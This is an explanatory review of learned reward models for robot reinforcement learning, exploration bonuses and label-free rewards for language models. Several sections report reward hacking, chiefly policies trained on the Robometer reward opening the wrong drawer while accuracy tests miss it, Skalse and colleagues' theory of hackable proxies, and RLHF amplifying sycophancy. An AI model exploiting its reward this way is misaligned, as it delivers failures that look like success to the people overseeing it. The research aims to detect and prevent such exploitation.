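Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on its use. To select the best of several recorded attempts, or to filter training data, a model only has to rank whole attempts correctly. Robometer and RoboReward already do this well enough to be useful. RoboReward filters attempts well even though it misses nearly all setbacks, because the final state often shows whether the robot succeeded.

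Guiding a policy step by step demands much more of an evaluator than comparing finished attempts. Suppose an evaluator compares consecutive moments and gives 1 for progress, −1 for a setback, and 0 when it detects neither. If it detects every opening of the drawer but only half of the closings, each cycle earns an average of 0.5. The robot could then collect reward indefinitely by opening and closing the drawer, the kind of loop that potential-based shaping prevents. Missed setbacks matter less in comparisons of finished attempts, because the recordings don't change in response to the scores.

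A policy changes during training, and it may reach situations in which the score no longer reflects success at the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore recommend testing reward models on selection and on rejecting known bad behaviour before using them in full policy training. For step-by-step guidance, they say a model should lower the reward when progress is lost, check conditions such as which drawer the instruction named, and report when the camera doesn't show enough. None of the 27 evaluators met all three requirements.

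## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward?

A policy trained against a learned reward produces more of whatever the reward model scores highly, including failures that resemble success. In one set of experiments, a robot became better at opening the drawer named in its instruction and also much more likely to open a different one. The reward model had done well on an accuracy test, and the success rate rose during training, so neither of the usual checks revealed the problem.

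### One policy, two rewards

Luo and colleagues ran these experiments on the simulated cabinet. Their initial policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it instead pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open, which they call a wrong-object failure. Most of the remaining attempts made little progress.

They trained copies of this policy with PPO for 5,040 attempts each and changed only the reward. Some copies received Robometer's probability of success, and others received the completed fraction of the 54 mm. Both rewards arrived once, at the end of each attempt. They also tested RoboReward-8B and the reward recipe that Robometer's developers recommend. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

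| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed fraction | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, developers' recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The 1.6-point rise is within the margin of error, whereas wrong-object failures rose by 9 to 14 points in each of the five Robometer runs. Policies trained on the two rewards ended up about equally far from the initial policy, so Robometer did not simply change the policy more.

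The developers' recipe subtracts a penalty for each step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. A robot could therefore end the attempt and avoid further penalties by opening the wrong drawer.

The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, which ran the policies without further training. In 120 attempts per condition, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 10.0% after training on the completed fraction, and 24.2% after training on Robometer. Success rose from 10.8% to 20.0% with the completed fraction and to 17.5% with Robometer.

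### Why the accuracy test missed it

AUROC, a common accuracy measure, is how often a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. On 512 attempts by the initial policy, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. It was 0.539, barely better than guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, and 0.914 when they were compared with all other failures.

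There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\frac{352}{424}\times 0.914=0.850$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The easy failures hide the difficult ones.

Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues rescored recordings with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60.

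Liang and colleagues used attempts at other tasks in training, which probably taught Robometer to distinguish drawers from cups more often than one drawer from another. Robometer did well on look-alike failures in the benchmark of real videos, but evidently not as well on this policy's failures.

### Which outcomes become more frequent

If training includes a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for leaving the initial policy, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is

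$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau)\propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\tau$ is a complete attempt and $r(\tau)$ is its reward. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% are wrong-object failures and 69% are other failures, with invented scores of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20. With $\beta=0.5$, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Old probability | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
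|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.17 | 4.06 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.14 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.69 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 46% |

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score exceeds the overall average. The overall average at the start is 0.35, and successes and wrong-object failures both score well above it. Both therefore replace other failures, even though the reward model correctly scores successes highest. In the experiment, Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The trained policies ended with about 27% successes, 25% wrong-object failures and 48% other failures.

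A second study by Luo and colleagues started from another policy and compared the same test episodes before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, wrong-object failures replaced 189 failures of other kinds but only 45 successes. Another 302 failures of other kinds became successes.

Stronger optimisation makes small differences between the top scores matter more. The next table keeps the same starting probabilities and compares the invented scores with a version in which wrong-object failures score 0.70 and successes score 0.65.

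| $\beta$ | Success scores higher: success / wrong object | Wrong object scores higher: success / wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% / 23% | 28% / 26% |
| 0.1 | 65% / 33% | 42% / 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% / 6% | 9% / 91% |

When the reward ranks outcomes in the wrong order, the success rate more than doubles before it collapses. A falling success rate is the usual sign of over-optimisation, including in language models, but here it would appear late. Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a simpler experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise. They ran GRPO on Robometer twice, with 64 attempts per measurement. In the first run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 while successes fell from 12 to 4. In the second, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 while successes fell from 10 to 4.

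Under strong optimisation, average scores are a poor guide to which outcome becomes more common if scores vary a lot within an outcome. The exponential weights rare high scores heavily, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that these scores can make one group of a language model's answers more common than another even when its average score is lower.

The formula also only reweights behaviour that the initial policy already produces, while training can create new behaviour. When the researchers reweighted the initial policy's recordings to match the reward gain from Robometer training, wrong-object failures rose by 7.2 points, compared with a measured rise of 10.2 points over eight runs.

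### Predicting the failure before training

Applying the rule requires only attempts by the initial policy, so Luo and colleagues could test it in advance on another task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, so a wrong stack usually took the place of a correct one. Applying the rule to this task therefore meant comparing the scores of the wrong and correct stacks.

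With a nearly red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, whichever cube was there. It gave much lower scores to stacks made with a blue decoy. When the researchers trained with both decoy colours, the combined scores therefore favoured the red cube's position. They settled on their predictions before each set of training runs.

| Position of red cube | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
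|---|---|---|---|
| First | nearly red | increase | 20% → 69% |
| Second | nearly red | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | nearly red or blue | no increase | 18% → 0% |

Training on the simulator's success signal removed wrong stacks in the first placement too. Training on Robometer's reward raised success to 88% in the second placement and 84% in the third, so the same reward model can work well or badly as a training signal depending on where two cubes are placed.

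The researchers turned the rule into a test to run before training. Someone labels the initial policy's attempts, the reward model scores them, and the test fails if wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. However, someone has to know which failure to label, so the test would miss a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

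### When can a proxy not be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this problem for any pair of reward functions. One is the true reward and the other is a proxy, the reward used in its place. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

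where $J$ is the expected return. It doesn't matter whether a person wrote the proxy or a model learned it, so the theory covers the boat that circled a lagoon as well as the robot at the wrong drawer.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but the proxy never ranks a truly worse set of rooms above a better one.

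The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and doing so half of the time, has a proxy return and a true return of 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't remove the problem. For a finite set of policies, however, some useful proxy always differs from the true reward and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of the finite-set theorem, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line.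 It also proves that an imperfect world model can lead to the same kind of reversal, even when the reward is right.

In the drawer experiment, over eight runs per reward, the policies trained on Robometer scored 0.056 higher on Robometer than those trained on the completed fraction, but succeeded 4.5 percentage points less often.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict, because a pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if training would never find the two policies they rank in opposite order. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the initial policy. Under that definition, Robometer training was not hacking if only success counts, because success rose. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the gain of 10.2 points and the loss of 10.9 roughly cancel. Applying this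 definition therefore still requires deciding how bad it is to open the wrong drawer.

A reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret, meaning that the trained policy falls far short of the best possible return. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* by Fluri and colleagues (2025) for this result. Suppose a reward model gives 1 instead of 0 in 1% of its training examples and is right in the rest, so its average error is 0.01. If the policy learns to produce those situations 60% of the time, the average error becomes 0.6. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound for language models that multiplies the error on the training data by a factor for how far the policy has moved from that data.

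### Rendering the scene again

A stronger penalty for leaving the initial policy only slows the problem down. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures under Robometer kept growing as the policy moved further away. Luo and colleagues therefore changed what the reward model receives:

1. After an attempt, the program restores the simulator to its state at each of the eight scored frames.
2. It puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its initial position.
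3. It renders the frames again and gives them to the same Robometer model.

A robot that has opened only the upper drawer now appears to have opened nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed. Training on the new scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, and results were similar for training on the completed fraction. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, training on the new scores raised success from 19% to 82% and eliminated wrong stacks. On the real arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8%, versus 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

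Re-rendering the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, failed. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer more than 1 mm, and training on the rule cut successes to 25 in 512 attempts.

Training on scores from re-rendered frames requires a simulator, although the resulting policy can run on a real robot. Re-rendering also hides side effects in the frames that Robometer scores. If the robot knocks over a cup on its way to the drawer, the cup appears upright in those frames.

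A small task-specific model also worked as the reward. In the study that started from another policy, Luo and colleagues used the drawer classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts, and success rose by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave almost the same result, so the general model added no measurable benefit to the classifier. The classifier's training examples included attempts by policies already trained against a learned reward, which directly showed the failures it needed to reject.

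### Training on bad behaviour

Failed attempts can also improve a general reward model. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that robotics needs much more data on failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour, which researchers often discard. They compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot attempts. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. All three also gave high rewards to one video from the researchers' own robot in which a lid hit a bowl that the instruction said to avoid.

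Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to the prompt of one model, GVL, without retraining it. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding images from failed attempts improved the ranking by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failure improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. They did not train a policy on the improved rewards, and the drawer experiment shows that a good overall ranking does not guarantee that such training will succeed.

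Two later studies did train policies. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) adapted Robometer with five or ten examples per task, mostly failures. The examples came from one of four sources: an operator guiding the arm through mistakes, the policy's own mistakes, a person acting out mistakes by hand, or a simulator. On three real tasks, policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded in 40% of attempts on average, and those trained with the adapted versions succeeded in 60 to 73%. The original was especially harmful on cup stacking, where training with it cut success from 45% to 5%. Because some cups were already stacked, it scored the task as about half complete before the robot had moved any.

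Adapting Robometer on ten of the policy's own attempts per task improved its ranking, but using twenty made the ranking worse than no adaptation, though the researchers also trained for longer on the larger set. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, ranking accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained policy's success (0.40), and the correlation was statistically uncertain. The training reward also included a human label for success, and the researchers measured only success, so their results don't show whether failures on the wrong object became rarer.

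Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, trained a reward model on 23,608 simulated attempts, most of them failures, with labels for what went wrong and when. Their reward adds predicted progress and success, then subtracts limited penalties for predicted mistakes. On five tasks, the initial policy succeeded 38.0% of the time. Training the policy raised this to 40.8% with the simulator's success signal, 40.0% with a learned reward for progress and success alone, and 50.6% with the penalties included.

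A learned reward can therefore work better than a correct but sparse success signal, perhaps because it also gives the policy feedback on mistakes along the way. But this reward model was trained on thousands of labelled attempts in the same simulator, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

For failures like the wrong drawer, Luo and colleagues recommend training examples that show the right action on the wrong object. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) describes how to make them by editing a recorded scene so that the gripper is approaching a different object. The edit moves the correct object out of the way and leaves the robot's pose unchanged, so the good and bad examples differ mainly in which object the gripper is approaching.

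## Can general and task-specific rewards be combined?

Researchers have combined general and task-specific rewards successfully, but simply adding the two is unreliable. On 61 Atari games, adding a novelty bonus to the game score helped about as often as it hurt. Some researchers avoid this problem by using the general reward first and the task reward afterwards, and others adjust the bonus automatically during training. Others learn the extra reward from the task itself, and in recent robot experiments one such reward worked better than two general ones.

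### General reward first, task reward later

Adeniji and colleagues argue that a learned reward's mistakes do less harm in pretraining than in final training, because later training on the task reward can still correct them. Pretraining mainly needs variety, and a video-language model can supply a different reward for every sentence. Their method, LAMP, combines Plan2Explore's novelty reward with a much lower-weighted language reward. R3M computes the language reward by comparing the first image of the episode with the current one and scoring how well the instruction describes the change.

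The agent practised at a simulated table with randomly chosen household objects. Images from the Ego4D videos, on which R3M had trained, covered the table and walls. The policy took an instruction as input, so for each task the researchers picked a sentence that roughly described it and kept that sentence fixed. During fine-tuning, they trained only a final layer of the critic but updated all the other networks in full.

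On most of the manipulation tasks, agents pretrained on novelty alone learned faster than agents without pretraining. LAMP matched or beat novelty alone, and it beat training from scratch on every task. The evidence is limited, because the researchers ran each method only three times per task and chose tasks that the arm could do without turning its gripper. Pretraining was also slow, taking 20 to 24 hours per 100,000 steps, compared with 16 to 19 hours for fine-tuning, and the researchers warn that larger video-language models could slow it further.

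They also tested whether the meaning of the instructions mattered. On a cup-lifting task, the best instructions combined a suitable verb with varied names for the objects on the table, but unsuitable verbs and nouns did only moderately worse. The researchers also tried replacing the instructions with lines from Shakespeare. Without the novelty reward, agents pretrained on Shakespeare later learned about as well as those pretrained on sensible instructions, but with it they did much worse.

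Adeniji and colleagues suggest that the novelty reward makes the agent try many things, and the language reward mainly directs it towards sensible ones. This fits their finding that the two rewards worked about equally well alone and best when mixed. But the Shakespeare result shows that part of the benefit doesn't depend on understanding the instruction. The score for a meaningless sentence still changes with the camera image, and trying to raise that score may be enough to make an agent move objects around.

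### Adding a bonus to the task reward

An exploration bonus is active at the same time as the task reward:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, so an agent that acts at random may never earn one. A bonus for novelty gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

Burda and colleagues added their RND novelty bonus to the game score and had to decide how each reward should treat the end of a game. If the agent counts all future novelty as lost when it dies, it becomes too cautious to attempt a difficult jump into a new room. If it doesn't count future points as lost, it could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again. They therefore had the critic estimate future novelty across games and future points within the current game separately,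 then added the two estimates. This increased the number of rooms the agent found, but not its average score.

Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed the level. The researchers believe it was the first to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their training runs used 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of continuous play at normal speed.

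A bonus can also distract an agent from an easy task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small grid world in which one spot at the top pays 1 for every step the agent spends there. In a corridor at the bottom, dots appear in new places each episode, so the novelty bonus there persists. Suppose that an episode lasts 100 steps, the paying spot is 20 steps away, and the corridor gives a bonus of 0.5 per step from the start. If we ignore any bonus on the way to the paying spot, the returns are:

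| Bonus weight $\lambda$ | Going to the paying spot | Staying in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 |

With a weight of 1, the rewarded spot is still the better choice, but an agent that hasn't found it yet may settle for the corridor. With a weight of 2, even an agent that knows about both would choose the corridor. The bonus isn't based on a potential, so Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that adding it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the experiment, agents with the RND bonus earned less task reward than agents without it.

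### How often bonuses help

Researchers had often tested bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made it hard to tell what the bonus contributed. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested RND, ICM and two bonuses based on estimated visit counts, all with the same strong algorithm, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames. It compared them with a much simpler form of exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 60 games. The table shows some of the average scores a quarter of the way through training.

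| Game | Random actions only | RND | Visit counts (CTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 |
| Robotank | 62.2 | 62.0 | 4.6 |

By the end of training, RND and both count-based bonuses averaged close to 5,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, far more than random actions alone. RND did no better than the older count-based bonuses. On six other games considered hard to explore, including *Gravitar* and *Venture*, no bonus gave a visible advantage. Across the whole set of games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them on others by roughly the same amount, and the improvements weren't concentrated in the hard games.

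Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. Researchers usually tune bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might make agents explore too much in other games, but tuning RND and CTS on five other games didn't change the overall conclusion. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games either, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

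One likely explanation is that Rainbow can replay an important experience many times, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that sends it back to the same situation. Also, the list of hard games dates from 2016 and is based on the failures of a weaker algorithm. The comparison isn't entirely fair to RND, though. Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to Burda and colleagues' result.

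The most consistent gains came from NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network. The noise makes the agent try different actions but doesn't change the reward, so it can't draw the agent away from the task.

### Adjusting the bonus during training

Chen and colleagues wanted to keep the bonus where it helps and suppress it where it doesn't. Their method, EIPO, maximises the sum of both rewards under the constraint that the policy earns as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. Nobody knows how much that best policy would earn, so EIPO trains a second policy as a stand-in:

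1. A mixed policy trains on $(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}}$, and a task-only policy trains on the task reward. They take turns collecting experience for both.
2. The program estimates which policy earns more task reward.
3. If the mixed policy earns less, the program raises $\alpha$, which gives the task more weight. If the mixed policy earns more, the program lowers $\alpha$.

In the example with a bonus weight of 2, the rewarded spot is worth $80(1+\alpha)$ and the corridor is worth 100, so the rewarded spot becomes the better choice again once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.25. In the real grid-world experiment, $\alpha$ fell for about half a million steps while the agent was searching, and rose after it found the rewarded spot.

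The researchers then trained agents on 61 Atari games and estimated the probability that one method would outscore another. Agents with an ordinary RND bonus had about even odds of beating agents with no bonus (a probability of 0.49). With EIPO, the same bonus raised that probability to 0.65. EIPO also had a probability of 0.59 of beating a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule can't suit every game. In Carnival, for instance, $\alpha$ fell late in training, giving exploration more weight, and the score jumped.

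On the games where RND already helped, EIPO's average was only slightly higher than the best RND variant's, and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from avoiding harm in the other games. The constraint is also weaker in practice than in theory, because the stand-in policy may be poor. An early test with ICM in place of RND gave less consistent gains, possibly because the settings that worked for RND don't suit every bonus.

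EIPO can't make up for a bonus that rewards the wrong things, so other researchers have tried to improve the bonus with pretrained models. Andres and Del Ser (2024), in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, studied one called FoMoRL:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{\|\text{CLIP}(s_{t+1}) - \text{CLIP}(s_t)\|}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator is the change in CLIP's encoding of the scene from one step to the next, and $N$ is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the episode. RIDE uses the same formula but learns its encoder during training. When the bonus used an image of the whole grid, FoMoRL agents needed 4.1 million steps to learn to cross a chain of 12 rooms, while RIDE agents still hadn't learned to after 30 million. In a world with more kinds of objects, RIDE needed 2.1 million steps and FoMoRL 5.1 million,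 perhaps because CLIP's encoding can't adapt to the task.

FoMoRL took 25.3 million steps to learn the 12-room world without the visit count, so this simple handcrafted part of the bonus mattered a lot. Andres and Del Ser also mention earlier work by Yuqing Du and colleagues that guides an agent with high-level instructions from a language model.

### The best reward for a limited learner

In all these methods, somebody chooses the general reward before training. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto instead asked which reward would make a particular learner perform best. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, describe this optimal reward as the one that leads the learner to earn the most of the designer's own reward in its environment. It can differ from the designer's reward because real agents have limited memory, computing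 power and experience.

Suppose a robot has 200 attempts to learn to open a drawer, and random movements open it once in 1,000 attempts. If the robot is rewarded only for opening the drawer, it has an 82% chance of never receiving any reward. If random movements touch the handle once in 20 attempts, a reward for touching it gives the robot about ten early examples to learn from. The best reward for this robot therefore probably includes touching the handle, even though the designer doesn't care about that. With unlimited practice, the robot could learn without this extra reward.

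Booth and colleagues found that a reward tuned for one algorithm often fails with another. The optimal reward problem takes this dependence as its starting point and optimises the reward for the learner that will use it. If $\eta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, the aim is to maximise

$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\bigl[G^{\text{life}}\bigr]$$

where $\theta_0$ is the agent's starting policy, $\mathcal{T}$ is its task, and $G^{\text{life}}$ is the total task reward it collects while learning from the reward $\eta$ defines. The average is over starting policies and tasks. Early work tried out candidate rewards one after another, which was practical only for simple rewards such as a liking for certain objects.

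Zheng and colleagues replaced this search with a gradient:

1. The policy's parameters $\theta$ change to $\theta'$ after a training step on the task reward plus the learned reward.
2. The program calculates how a small change in $\eta$ would have altered $\theta'$, and how that would have altered the task return:
$$\nabla_\eta J_{\text{task}} = \nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}}\;\nabla_\eta\theta'$$
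3. It adjusts $\eta$ in this direction, and the cycle repeats.

If a bonus for a certain movement leads to a policy that scores more points, the bonus grows. Training adjusts the policy to increase both rewards, but it adjusts the learned reward only to increase the task return.

Agents with the learned reward outscored those without it on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers reported the best of up to 24 combinations of settings per game for the learned reward but used the standard settings for the other agents. In a test with five simulated bodies, where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, they did not tune the settings for each task. The learned reward improved results on four tasks and worsened them on one. On three of the five, agents trained only on the learned reward did about as well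 as agents trained on both, so the learned reward had captured much of the task.

### A reward learned over many lifetimes

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a learned reward function whose network receives an agent's whole history, so it can reward the agent for visiting a place the first time but not on later visits. Each agent starts with a random policy, trains for hundreds of episodes on the learned reward alone, and is then replaced by a new agent. Only the reward function carries over from one agent to the next.

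In one grid world, each agent had 200 episodes to find and revisit a hidden goal, which moved when a new agent started. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to return to it. Visit counts and ICM kept encouraging exploration even after the goal was found. The system was not programmed to reward novelty, but learned to do so because searching was useful for this set of tasks.

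In another world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent for going to the object that was still the better one. This made the agent's behaviour less fixed, so it adapted faster to the swap. The penalty increased the total designer's reward over the agent's lifetime, even though it discouraged the choice that earned more of that reward at the time.

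The learned reward also worked for agents it hadn't been trained with, including those with reversed controls, diagonal moves, or a different learning algorithm. A policy transferred from earlier tasks did badly with reversed controls because it specified which buttons to press. When the agent stayed the same, though, agents using the best policy-transfer method learned faster than agents starting from scratch with the learned reward. All these tests took place in small grid worlds, and the reward needed many lifetimes of training.

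### Learning from successes and failures

Success Visitation Matching, or SVM, learns a dense reward for a single task while the agent practises. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, it needs only a record of which attempts succeeded. The reward is

$$r(s,a) = r_{\text{success}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

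where $w^+$ is how often action $a$ in state $s$ appears at that point in successful attempts, and $w^-$ is how often it appears in failed ones. The clip keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If reaching for the middle handle appears in 30% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is $\log 3$, or 1.1. If reaching for the upper handle appears in 10% of successes and 30% of failures, it is −1.1.

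Camera images rarely repeat, so the program trains a discriminator to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. If the discriminator assigns a step probability $f$ of coming from a successful attempt, the program can use $f/(1-f)$ in place of the ratio. A probability of 0.75 again gives $\log 3$. The program updates the discriminator as new attempts come in.

The researchers proved that if actions always have the same effects, any policy that is best under this reward is also best under the success check. The agent can then succeed again from any step that once led to success. This guarantee can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a robot has tried ten times to place a cup carefully on a shelf and succeeded nine times, and has thrown the cup once and landed it there by luck. Throwing has appeared only in a success, so it gets the maximum bonus. Careful placement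 appears in 90% of the successes and in the only failure, which gives $\log 0.9$, or about −0.1. The bonus therefore favours throwing until the robot has thrown and missed a few times.

In simulated kitchens, the researchers used SVM to improve robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. They added SVM to the success check and compared this with the success check alone and with several other additions, including an RND bonus and progress estimates from the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Policies trained with SVM learned faster or reached a higher success rate, and on one set of three tasks they reached about 90% while the other methods made no progress. The researchers tested Gemini in only some of these experiments because of the cost.

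On a real arm, SVM raised success above 80% on three tasks: moving an object into a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With only the success check, the robot failed to improve on the first two in the same amount of practice. The discriminator's negative examples included failed attempts, and in a simulated test, the policy learned more slowly as the researchers replaced more of these with successful attempts.

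SVM needs some successes to learn from. The policies in the main experiments already had some ability at their tasks, and when the researchers trained a policy from scratch, they supplied 200 successful demonstrations. If every attempt has failed, $w^+$ is zero everywhere and every step receives the same penalty, so the robot can't learn from the reward where to go. It then still needs demonstrations or a general reward to reach its first success.

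## Can language models be trained on rewards that need no task labels?

Language models can improve when trained on rewards that need no task labels, but how far they improve depends on where the reward comes from. Rewards computed from ordinary text have improved models with up to 14 billion parameters. Rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers raise its scores at first, but on large sets of problems they eventually make it worse. Some models have improved when trained on random rewards, so a higher score doesn't prove that a reward measured anything useful.

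### Prediction without a reward

Ordinary pretraining of a language model involves no reward. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really comes next and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the logarithm is −1.39, and raising the probability to 0.5 improves this to −0.69. Because the text supplies the right answer, the program can calculate directly how to change each parameter.

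Reinforcement learning takes far more computation per token of text, because the model has to write its own attempts. But it can train the model to write what most documents leave out, such as the reasoning between a question and its answer.

### Rewards from raw text

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, or RPT, turned next-token prediction into a task with a reward:

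1. The program cuts a text at some point and shows the model the first part.
2. The model writes eight chains of thought, which are passages of reasoning, and ends each with a guess about how the text continues.
3. The program compares each guess $y$, which is $l$ bytes long, with the real continuation $x_{\ge t}$:
$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = x_{\ge t}[1{:}l] \text{ and a token ends at byte } l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$
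4. Training makes the chains of thought that led to correct guesses more likely.

The researchers started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which could already reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions. A smaller model picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. The model being trained wrote about eight chains of thought for each of 256 contexts per step, or about two million over 1,000 steps, each up to about 8,000 tokens long.

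On the hardest tokens, the original model's ordinary predictions were right 20.4% of the time, and reinforcement pre-training (RPT) raised accuracy to 23.8%. When the original model reasoned before guessing, it was right only 1.4% of the time, so part of the training probably taught it what the task was.

Dong and colleagues then trained both models on 256 questions with known answers and tested them on 200 others. The RPT model scored 58.3% and the original 52.7%, a difference of about 11 questions. Most of that gap existed before this training. A third copy, trained on the same maths texts by ordinary prediction, scored only 13.0%, perhaps because the texts lacked the long reasoning that the model had previously learned to write. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, RPT raised the score from 68.9% to 71.1% without any further training.

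RPT's reward is all or nothing. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward a chain of thought $c$ for how much it raises the probability of the right token:

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

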